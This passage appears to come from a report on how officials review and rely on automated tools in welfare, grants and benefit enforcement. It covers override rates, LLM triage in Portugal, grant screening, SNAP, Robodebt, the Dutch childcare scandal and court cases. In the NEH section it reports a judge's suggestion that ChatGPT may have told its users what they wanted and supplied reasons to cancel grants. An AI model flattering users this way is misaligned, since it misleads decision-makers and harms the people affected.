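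According to HIIG, responsibility became unclear in Poland because the ministry had designed the tool to advise clerks, but many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker. Nobody has examined the case if the ministry relies on the clerk's judgement and the clerk relies on the ministry's formula.

Fear of blame is harder to document. Counsellors had to record their reasons only when they changed a profile, which gave them a motive to accept the software's profiles even when they had doubts. Fear of blame may have influenced the Fribourg caseworkers too.

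Automation itself can worsen these conditions. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation* summarises ethnographic research and workshops in eight European countries: Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. New systems often brought caseworkers extra tasks, stress and shifting responsibilities, and many felt they were losing specialist knowledge. The summary gives no figures, so it is unclear how common each problem is.

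The loss of knowledge could matter most in the long run. Allegheny's workers had experience working without a score, but an official who has only ever worked with one may not learn what to look for in the records. AUTO-WELF also found that agencies rarely involve caseworkers in designing the systems, and recommends that they do. A Polish counsellor could have told the ministry that homelessness was missing from the list of answers.

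### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two grant offices use the same tool. In each office, the tool gives a wrong recommendation on 100 of 1,000 applications, and officials override 80 recommendations, a rate of 8%. Officials in the first office usually override when a document contradicts a figure on the screen, while those in the second usually do so when an applicant phones to complain.

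| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that correct an error | 60 | 10 |
| Overrides that spoil a right recommendation | 20 | 70 |
| Errors that officials miss | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 160 |

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 100 wrong decisions in either office. Review reduced that number by 40 in the first office and increased it by 60 in the second. In the accuracy formula, *d* is 0.60 in the first office and 0.10 in the second, and *f* is about 0.02 in the first and 0.08 in the second. An applicant like Mrs Doran, who might never think to complain, would do badly in the second office.

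If a manager thought 8% was too low and asked both offices for more overrides, the second office could easily get worse. A target for fewer overrides might stop the first office from correcting errors. Even a rate of 0.58% could be right for a tool that hardly ever makes a mistake.

To tell the offices apart, specialists could recheck 40 overrides from each. They would expect about 30 to be correct in the first office and 5 in the second. But an office could score well on that test by overriding only the most obvious errors, so the specialists should also recheck files where officials followed the software. In 300 such files from each office, they would expect about 13 wrong decisions in the first and 29 in the second, a difference that is usually large enough to distinguish them.

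The agency would also have to log each change to the inputs, with the old value, the new value and the document that supports the change. Otherwise, if an official replaced Mrs Doran's €27,400 with €16,900 and ran the rule engine again, the engine would recommend the grant and the log would show no override.

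## Tests of tools that choose which applications a person checks

An override log covers only the files and figures that an official looked at. Software increasingly chooses which applications, or which parts of them, an official checks, a practice called triage. The software might pick 200 of 1,000 claims for review, or it might tick off most of a checklist and leave the rest to the official.

Triage can improve decisions by saving attention for difficult files. In the earlier example of a tool with 100 errors in 1,000 applications, reviewing only the 200 complicated files gave better results than reviewing all 1,000. But 40 of the errors were in the other 800 files, and the official would have missed those however well she knew the rules. If triage passes on a share *t* of the errors and the official corrects a share *d* of the ones she sees, the agency corrects *t* × *d* of all the errors,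 or 36% when both shares are 60%. Training and better screens can raise *d* but don't affect *t*.

The harm also depends on whether the agency pays or refuses the applications nobody checks. The hidden errors are mostly wrongful awards if it pays them, and wrongful denials if it refuses them.

### Portugal's home-renovation claims

Portugal has used triage in a programme much like Mrs Doran's, which reimburses householders for new windows, insulation, heating systems, solar panels and water-saving measures. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe the software they built for it in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*. The programme had a budget of €30 million and received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. A reviewer had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application.

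The software first converts the applicant's form into a structured list and links each document to the right application. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, then extracts details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total, and the software compares them with the form. If the applicant claimed €1,254 and the invoice shows €1,323, the software marks the item "Manual Check". If the form and the invoice name the same person, it marks the item "No Verification Needed". The software could not process the file types of about 10% of the documents, and it flagged those for reviewers to check by hand.

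The software processed all the applications in less than three weeks, at about 9 cents each. Reviewer productivity rose by 20.1%, which shortened the whole evaluation by more than two months.

Because Mrs Doran's form and tax statement agreed, similar software would have marked her outdated income "No Verification Needed".

### The test on 200 applications

Marques and colleagues tested the software on about 7,000 checklist items across 200 applications. They judged that reviewers could skip 76% of the items, because the output was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. Overall, 88% of outputs were accurate, and most errors were minor.

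The error that matters most for oversight is a real discrepancy that the software marks as fine. Marques and colleagues call this a "false positive" and describe its rate in their test as negligible. But in a programme of this size, even a very low rate can mean many missed discrepancies. With 80 items for each of 80,000 applications, there are 6.4 million items, and reviewers could skip 76% of them, or about 4.9 million. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of the skipped items concealed a real discrepancy, reviewers would miss about 4,900 discrepancies, or roughly one for every sixteen applications.

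The test applications were also spread evenly across types of renovation, whereas heating and cooling systems made up 48% of real applications and insulation 1.4%. An even spread is a sensible way to find problems with rare types, but the resulting average does not describe the actual workload.

The developers prioritized avoiding false alarms when they chose a model, because each one makes extra work for a reviewer. Reviewers notice false alarms and may complain about them, but they don't see the discrepancies that the software misses. Developers who rely on reviewers' feedback could therefore end up with a tool that raises too few alarms.

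Some Portuguese reviewers lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, usually minor ones or false alerts. Others, particularly experienced reviewers, reported saving up to 40% of their time. Marques and colleagues recommend explaining the tool's limits so that reviewers become more tolerant of small errors. That might well increase its use, but reviewers would not learn from it how often an item marked as fine was wrong.

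The productivity gain is small for a tool that lets people skip three-quarters of the items. Marques and colleagues say a lot of manual work remained in other tasks. Some reviewers may also have kept checking items they could have skipped, which would be slower but safer. A record of how often they opened the documents behind those items would show this.

### Fewer appeals

Marques and colleagues also compared applications from before and after the software arrived.

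| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to applicants for clarification, per application | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Decisions that applicants appealed | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Reviewers may have made fewer mistakes and decided more consistently with the tool, but the comparison had no control group. The developers joined after the evaluation had begun, so reviewers had more practice by the time they used the tool. The later applications may also have been simpler, or more of them may have met the conditions.

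Appeals also reveal few wrongful awards, because people rarely challenge them. If the software missed discrepancies, reviewers would approve more claims, and appeals would fall even if decisions had not improved. A randomised trial in which specialists decided a sample of claims from each group again would show whether appeals fell because decisions improved or because discrepancies were missed.

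### Summaries of business-grant applications

The same team built a tool for a €32 million programme that helps smaller Portuguese companies expand abroad. The applications average more than 50 pages. Reviewers select the relevant sections, and GPT-4o drafts a summary, looks for inconsistencies and proposes scores for some parts. The reviewers estimated that this could speed up their work by up to 30%.

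Marques and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4o's draft summaries were to the reviewers' summaries. Their main measure, cosine similarity, converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists; identical texts score 1. The average was 0.77 for 50 applications from earlier rounds, which reviewers had summarised without AI, and 0.99 for 11 applications from the new round, in which reviewers had the tool. Three other measures, based largely on shared wording, rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

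Marques and colleagues interpret this as a large gain in alignment and say that the tool helps reviewers standardise their evaluations. But reviewers who simply copied the tool's draft would produce the same figures. The 0.77 compares two summaries written independently, whereas the 0.99 compares a finished summary with a draft that the reviewer had on screen. Two people who summarise 50 pages separately hardly ever choose nearly the same words, so the reviewers probably kept most of GPT-4o's text.

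A reviewer may have left the draft alone because she read the whole application and found the draft accurate. But the similarity would be just as high if she had pasted in the draft without reading anything. Suppose the draft doesn't mention that a company's largest customer has gone bankrupt. The two summaries match almost perfectly if the reviewer misses the omission, and adding a sentence about the bankruptcy lowers the similarity, so the measure gives a better result when reviewers correct less.

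In an earlier test, GPT-4o classified the activities that companies proposed in 764 past applications. Its classifications matched the reviewers' about 70% of the time, and matched the companies' own more often. Reviewers who now rely on its output may therefore become more inclined to accept what applicants say about themselves. The agency could test for this by putting deliberate errors in the drafts and checking whether reviewers correct them.

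### Screening research proposals

Research funders are interested in using software earlier, to decide which proposals experts read. A funder can still reject a weak proposal that passes this screening, but experts never see a good proposal that the software excludes.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had already sent 323 to peer review and rejected the other 636. One method looked for keywords that people had chosen to match the programme's priorities. The other asked an LLM whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes.

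| | Keyword method | LLM system |
|---|---|---|
| Committee selected, method kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee selected, method missed | 68 | 175 |
| Committee rejected, method kept | 115 | 96 |
| Committee rejected, method excluded | 521 | 540 |

The LLM system missed more than half of the proposals the committee selected. It agreed with the committee on 72% of all proposals, but a program that rejected every proposal would have agreed on 66%. Of the 715 proposals the LLM system would have excluded, the committee had selected about a quarter.

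This result shows that a funder can't assume the more sophisticated tool is safer, but it doesn't show that keywords work better than LLMs in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model, and they combined it with fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. These rules may account for some of the misses. The keywords were also made for this programme, and if the team refined them on the same proposals, the comparison would favour them.

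The two methods disagreed on almost a third of the proposals, so a funder could exclude only the 495 that both rejected. It would then lose at most the 68 good proposals that the keyword method missed, and probably fewer.

In a larger test, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs to score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils instead of giving a yes or no. They compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with members of the final funding panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panellists. Panellists may agree more partly because they have all read the same reviews.

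Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as the chance of picking the better of two applications. Choices based on the model's scores would match the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They think the scores are too weak for final decisions but might help to identify the weakest proposals. To judge that use, a funder would need to know how many good proposals get very low scores from the model, which cannot be worked out from a correlation over the whole range.

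The models were at a disadvantage because they saw only two sections of each application and had to be fairly small to run inside a secure system. Larger models might do better, but reviewers disagree so much that no model could match all of them.

An older set of proposals gave similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had LLMs score 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation with the experts' scores was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B using only titles and summaries. With the full text, its correlation fell to 0.24. A person who judged a proposal's methods carefully would presumably do better with the full text, so the model may have been responding to topics or phrasing that experts tend to like.

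### A human check before rejection

The la Caixa foundation in Spain uses LLMs to screen research proposals. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the proposals with the lowest LLM scores go to two experts for a quick review, and the foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if both experts judge it weak. Every proposal not rejected at this stage gets a full review by three experts.

Under this arrangement, the full review can still reject a weak proposal that the software scores too highly, and two experts have a chance to notice a good one that it scores too low. Suppose the software puts 30 good proposals in the lowest group, and each expert wrongly dismisses one good proposal in five. If the experts make their mistakes independently, both will dismiss only about one of the 30 (30 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2). If they always make the same mistakes, the foundation loses six. Experts who know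 that a proposal has reached them because of a low score may be more likely to dismiss it, so mixing in a few high-scoring proposals would help.

The safeguard uses up some of the time the software saves. Sandström and Thelwall describe the reduction in the number of reviews as small.

Software can also sort applications into three groups: clear passes, clear failures and doubtful cases. Staff at a competition like MIT Solve's, where researchers tested how written reasons affect screeners, could then concentrate on the doubtful cases. This works only if the software reports low certainty when it is likely to be wrong. In that experiment, GPT-4's percentages were not a dependable measure of certainty. A good application that the software scored low with high certainty would end up among the clear failures, so someone would still have to check that group before the competition rejected anyone.

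### Finding errors in food assistance

In the United States, a new law has given states a strong reason to look for errors in SNAP, the food-assistance programme. The payment error rate is the share of benefit money that households receive above or below the correct amount. It was 10.6% nationally in the fiscal year 2025, and CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* reports that most of these errors are unintentional. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. WTOP's *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) sets out what changes from October 2027:

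| State's error rate | Share of benefit costs the state must pay |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6–8% | 5% |
| 8–10% | 10% |
| Above 10% | 15% |

Some states could owe more than a billion dollars a year. One way to reduce errors is to have an experienced employee check a case after the caseworker decides it but before any money goes out. States don't have enough staff to check every case this way, so they have to choose which ones to check.

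Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal audit data to simulate three ways of choosing which cases to review. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In the second, an LLM reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. The third combines the two: reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

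Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started with an error rate of 6% or more in the simulation. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both risk scores and the combined method reached the target, risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood based these figures on assumptions and did not use an actual LLM. He assumed that an LLM would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. He also assumed that a reviewer would need 5 minutes per flag and would correct 80% of the real errors flagged, but would need 10 minutes to search one part of a file that had no flag and would correct the errors there half the time.

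Much of the cost advantage follows from these assumptions. A reviewer checks 12 flags an hour, of which 9.6 are real, and corrects 7.7 errors. Without flags, she could search six parts of files an hour and would correct only three errors even if every part contained one, or 0.3 if one in ten did. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, risk scores cost only 2.8 times as much as the combined method. The combined method still cost less in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions he tried, but he considers it an open question whether AI can identify SNAP errors reliably enough.

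The simulation also shows how triage can miss errors. An LLM can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it. In Massachusetts, reviewers who relied on flags alone ran out of errors they could find while the state's error rate was still above 6%. The combined method can also miss errors because reviewers who check a flag don't search the rest of that file, which is one reason the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search the unflagged parts of such files too, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

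### The tools that states are buying

States are already using these tools without evidence of this kind. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, Newsweek) reports that Michigan's system reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, an average of less than $9 per case reviewed. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the ACLU wants to know whether the system makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with applicants who speak English as a second language.

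Nevada spent about $1 million on software that assigns a risk score to each potential error. SAS, the company that sells the software, says it helped caseworkers identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months. Nevada says the software has not caused wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product.

Florida's legislature approved $4 million for a similar purpose. The state's average error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%, but those figures end in May 2026, before the state signed its software contract in September. They therefore can't show whether the effort has backfired, as WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) suggests.

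The error rate may also encourage the wrong behaviour. It covers households that receive benefits but not people who qualify and were refused. As a finance expert told Blake, a state could improve its rate while an eligible family still goes without grocery money. A reviewer under pressure to lower the rate has a reason to pursue every flag that might lead to a refusal. Michigan says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision, but they can't correct a wrongful refusal if the software never shows them the file again.

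### Universal Credit reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects people for a review of their Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model only helps choose cases and that staff make all the decisions. The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

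Reviews can be intrusive, and most claimants who go through one have done nothing wrong. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, 21% of reviews find a payment error. To judge whether the department chooses well, we would also need to know how often random reviews would find an error.

Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked at a 2023 hearing of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee why the department was spending money on targeted reviews when they found errors in 30% of cases, the same share as random sampling. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate. The 30% and the 21% come from different years and sources, so they do not show that targeting has become worse. To answer Djanogly's question now, the department would have to publish the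 model's hit rate alongside that of a random sample from the same period.

Officials also admitted at the hearing that the system they were developing was biased, and said it was still at an early stage. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. The officials who review the cases can't easily notice this, because they never see the people the model did not flag.

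Hit rates for each group would give an early warning. Suppose the model flags 200 claims from older people and 100 from younger people, and reviewers find 12 errors in each group. The hit rates are 6% and 12%, so the model probably flags older people too readily. The comparison doesn't require knowing how the model works, which is useful because the DWP keeps some of its criteria secret to protect the system from abuse.

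It also matters which errors a tool is designed to find. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* summarises a report in which the Public Accounts Committee found that the Department for Work and Pensions' work on the causes of error had focused on claimants' mistakes rather than officials'. Official errors led to £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25. A model trained to find overpaid claimants could work as intended and still miss those errors.

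### Random checks of unflagged cases

An agency can find out what its software misses by having people check a random sample of the files it did not flag. Suppose the energy agency receives 1,000 applications and its software flags 200. Officials check these and find 60 errors. They also check a random sample of 100 from the other 800, which they would normally never look at, and find 4 errors.

| | Applications | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in total |
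|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 100 | 4 | 32 |

If 4% of the 800 unflagged applications contain an error, the software missed about 32 errors. It therefore flagged 60 of about 92 errors, so *t* is roughly 65%. Errors appeared in 30% of the flagged applications, compared with about 9% of all applications, so the software is clearly better than choosing at random.

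With only 100 checks, these estimates are rough. The true number of hidden errors could plausibly be from 9 to 79, which would put *t* between 43% and 87%. Even if the officials had found no errors in the sample, the other files could still contain about 24. The agency can get a better estimate by combining results from several months.

SNAP already audits random samples of cases. Every month, each state draws a sample of households that receive benefits, and auditors review their files again, interview them and gather new information. Auditors who only looked quickly at the same documents would repeat the software's mistakes. An agency also needs a separate sample of refused applicants to find wrongful denials, because a sample of recipients doesn't include them.

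Reviewers should not know which files come from the random sample, since they might look less carefully at an application they believe the software has cleared. If the checks happen after payment, as in SNAP, honest applicants do not have to wait for their money. The results can also improve the software's training data. Without them, the data would come only from flagged cases and would have the same distortion that arises when inspectors check one district more than another.

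The same method works for parts of an application. The Portuguese agency could have changed 3,000 randomly chosen items from "No Verification Needed" to "Manual Check". At a minute per item, the checks would have taken 50 hours in total across all its reviewers. If they had found no discrepancies, the true rate would probably be below one in a thousand, which would still allow up to about 4,900 discrepancies in the whole programme.

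## Court cases and official inquiries

Specialists who recheck a random sample of files compare each decision with the agency's rules. If a rule is unlawful, even careful specialists will mark wrong decisions as correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on an unlawful rule for more than four years.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually supplies yearly totals. The Robodebt scheme compared those totals with the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency. If a person did not explain a difference, the agency divided the yearly income evenly among the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and demanded the excess back. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the scheme pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the financial year 2010–11, using an inaccurate and unlawful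 method.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | True earnings | True entitlement | Averaged earnings | Entitlement after averaging |
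|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$125 |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$550 | A$1,000 | A$125 |

The recipient received 13 payments of A$550, or A$7,150, and was entitled to all of it. After averaging, her entitlement for those fortnights appears to be A$1,625, so the agency demands A$5,525 that she doesn't owe. The yearly total matches the tax record and the arithmetic is correct, so an official who checked both would find no error.

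Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out on the website Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have incomes that vary during the year, particularly students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

In principle, people could get a debt corrected by entering their fortnightly earnings online, asking staff for a review or appealing to a tribunal. But they needed payslips, sometimes from five years earlier. Before the scheme, compliance officers who found a mismatch had normally looked for evidence of fortnightly earnings themselves. Once the online version started in 2016, the software could raise a debt without an officer looking at the file.

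In early 2015, the Department of Social Services told the department running Robodebt that averaging might require a change in the law, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department that the scheme was producing debts people did not owe. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the scheme continued for everyone else.

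The public learned of the errors largely from people who had received the letters. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. That month the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

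### Flags and repayments in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents a childcare allowance. For several years a model gave applications a risk score, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, which the regulator called unlawful and discriminatory. The official could read the application and its documents but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation of the score and so could not know that nationality had contributed to the application's selection.

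Nationality affected which parents came under scrutiny. Under a separate rule, the tax administration then reclaimed a whole year's allowance if parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs. For example, a parent who had received €9,000 and could not prove payment of €300 might have to repay all €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

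The missing proof was a real gap in this parent's file. A more careful official would have found more such gaps and reclaimed more money, so closer attention would not have protected the parent.

The model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion. Fraud teams also investigated childcare agencies and stopped the allowances of the parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of some 230 families whose payments had been stopped this way. That year a legal adviser inside the tax administration warned in a memo that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but Parliament did not see the memo until much later. Parents, their lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually uncovered the rest of what had happened.

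In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021. People had written the repayment rule, applied it and upheld it in court, so the committee's findings don't support blaming the scandal only on an algorithm that misled officials.

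### Bank deposits as a means test in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. In the High Court case *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) described a process with several automated checks. People had to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compared their details with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and had banks check whether more than R624 had been paid into the applicant's account that month.

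The bank check did not distinguish income from other deposits. Suppose a woman receives R650 from her brother to buy school uniforms for his children and passes it on to her sister, who will do the shopping. Both women have a deposit above the limit, so the same money could disqualify both, even though it is not income for either of them.

Another problem was that old database entries could make unemployed people look employed. Of the 3.3 million applications that SASSA rejected in the grant's early months, 2.1 million failed because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that SASSA later said up to 85% of those rejections (about 1.8 million) may have been wrong.

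Applicants could get human review by appealing to an independent tribunal. But the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not included with the application, and the online form did not let them upload extra documents. A tribunal member could therefore see a deposit of R650 but not a letter from the applicant's brother explaining it. During the High Court case, the government conceded that this appeal process was too narrow.

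The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available for a grant on this scale, and argued that a wider appeal process could correct mistaken refusals. Judge Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but found that these safeguards excluded people who qualified and were meant to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He declared the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank check invalid. He defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. He also removed the word "not" from the rule on new evidence, so that applicants could submit it on appeal.

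He did, however, consider it legitimate for the application form to ask how much money a person had received in the last month, including gifts, as long as officials did not then count the gifts as income.

The ruling gives less information about how many people the bank check wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the check became a requirement for everyone. But the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 then and made everyone reapply, so the check probably accounts for only part of the fall.

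Allowing new evidence would give reviewers something to assess, but it would not make a poor test workable. If 500,000 refused applicants appealed in one month and each case took ten minutes, the tribunal would need about 83,000 hours, or a month's work from some 600 full-time staff.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it told the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The judges questioned whether the online system unfairly shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and reserved judgment. The court had still not ruled when the Department of Social Development later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has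 extended the grant until March 2028.

### When a score counts as the decision

The judge called the South African bank check "fully automated". When an official takes the final step, a court must first determine whether the official or the software made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to say which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

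The court had to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the right against solely automated decisions, covered the score itself. It held that calculating the score counts as such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

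The court's main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, OQ could ask the lender to explain its logic, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but would not have to tell her because it had not made the decision. A company could then avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to somebody else.

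The case was about private credit, but Article 22 also covers public bodies, so the reasoning probably extends to an agency that buys a score from a supplier and nearly always follows it. The court did not say how often a decision-maker must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An override rate can't show whether officials draw strongly on the score, because they may reach the same conclusion as the software by reading the file.

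A randomized trial that hides the score from officials in half of cases would provide better evidence of whether it influences their decisions. Suppose officials refuse 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores when they can see the score. If they still refuse 90 of 100 similar applicants when they cannot see it, the score makes little difference. If they refuse only 30, the score determines the outcome for most of the 95. No rule requires courts to use this measure.

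On this reasoning, Mrs Doran's flag would probably not count as the decision, because it only prompted a closer look. The rule engine's "condition failed" result might count if officials confirmed it in nearly every case without reading further. Better review could therefore change an agency's legal position as well as the accuracy of its decisions. But an agency might also be tempted to ask officials for a few token overrides, which would only make the review look more independent.

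### Grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge, McMahon (2026), described in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel. The court saw the prompt, the software's answers and the emails that followed. The case concerns existing awards rather than new applications.

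Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated the agency's grants low, medium or high by how closely they related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and similar themes, or marked them "N/A". Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit created to cut spending, then looked for further grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short descriptions of the "N/A" projects into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

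ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a study of ancient texts attributed to Moses, because the texts offered insight into "Jewish thought", and it linked a plan to digitise antique books with movable flaps to "inclusivity". Fox and his colleague did not read the applications or NEH's assessments of them, and neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities research.

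Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Language models tend to agree with their users, but the judge had no experiment to test this explanation. The wording of the question alone may explain the answers, since almost any history project relates in some way to somebody's identity or culture.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman and a qualified reviewer, received the lists with ChatGPT's explanations, but nobody told him where they came from. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was Fox's. The two DOGE employees rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with McDonald's typed signature.

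The explanations were so weak that they helped McDonald recognise mistakes, whereas the reasons given in the MIT Solve experiment were persuasive. Recognising the mistakes did not help the grantees, because he had no power to act on them. Anyone who read only the letters would have concluded that the head of the agency had decided every case.

ChatGPT's role emerged only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which did mention them.

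McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, points out that Fox's own keyword searches included "BIPOC" and "gay" but not terms such as "white" or "heterosexual". McMahon's holdings do not make it unlawful to use an LLM to sort grants. DOGE would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants even if the classification had been perfectly accurate.

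### A result that assessors cannot change

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for home care for older people. A trained assessor talks to the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight funding levels. HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department describes the tool as rule-based rather than AI. The department's May 2025 guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, but they have been unable to adjust it since the programme began on 1 November 2025. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

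According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the funding level, but must follow criteria and methods laid down in the rules. In practice, the delegate relies on what the assessor has entered in the tool. Neither the assessor, who meets the applicant, nor the delegate, who approves the result, can choose a higher level even when the tool has underestimated the applicant's needs.

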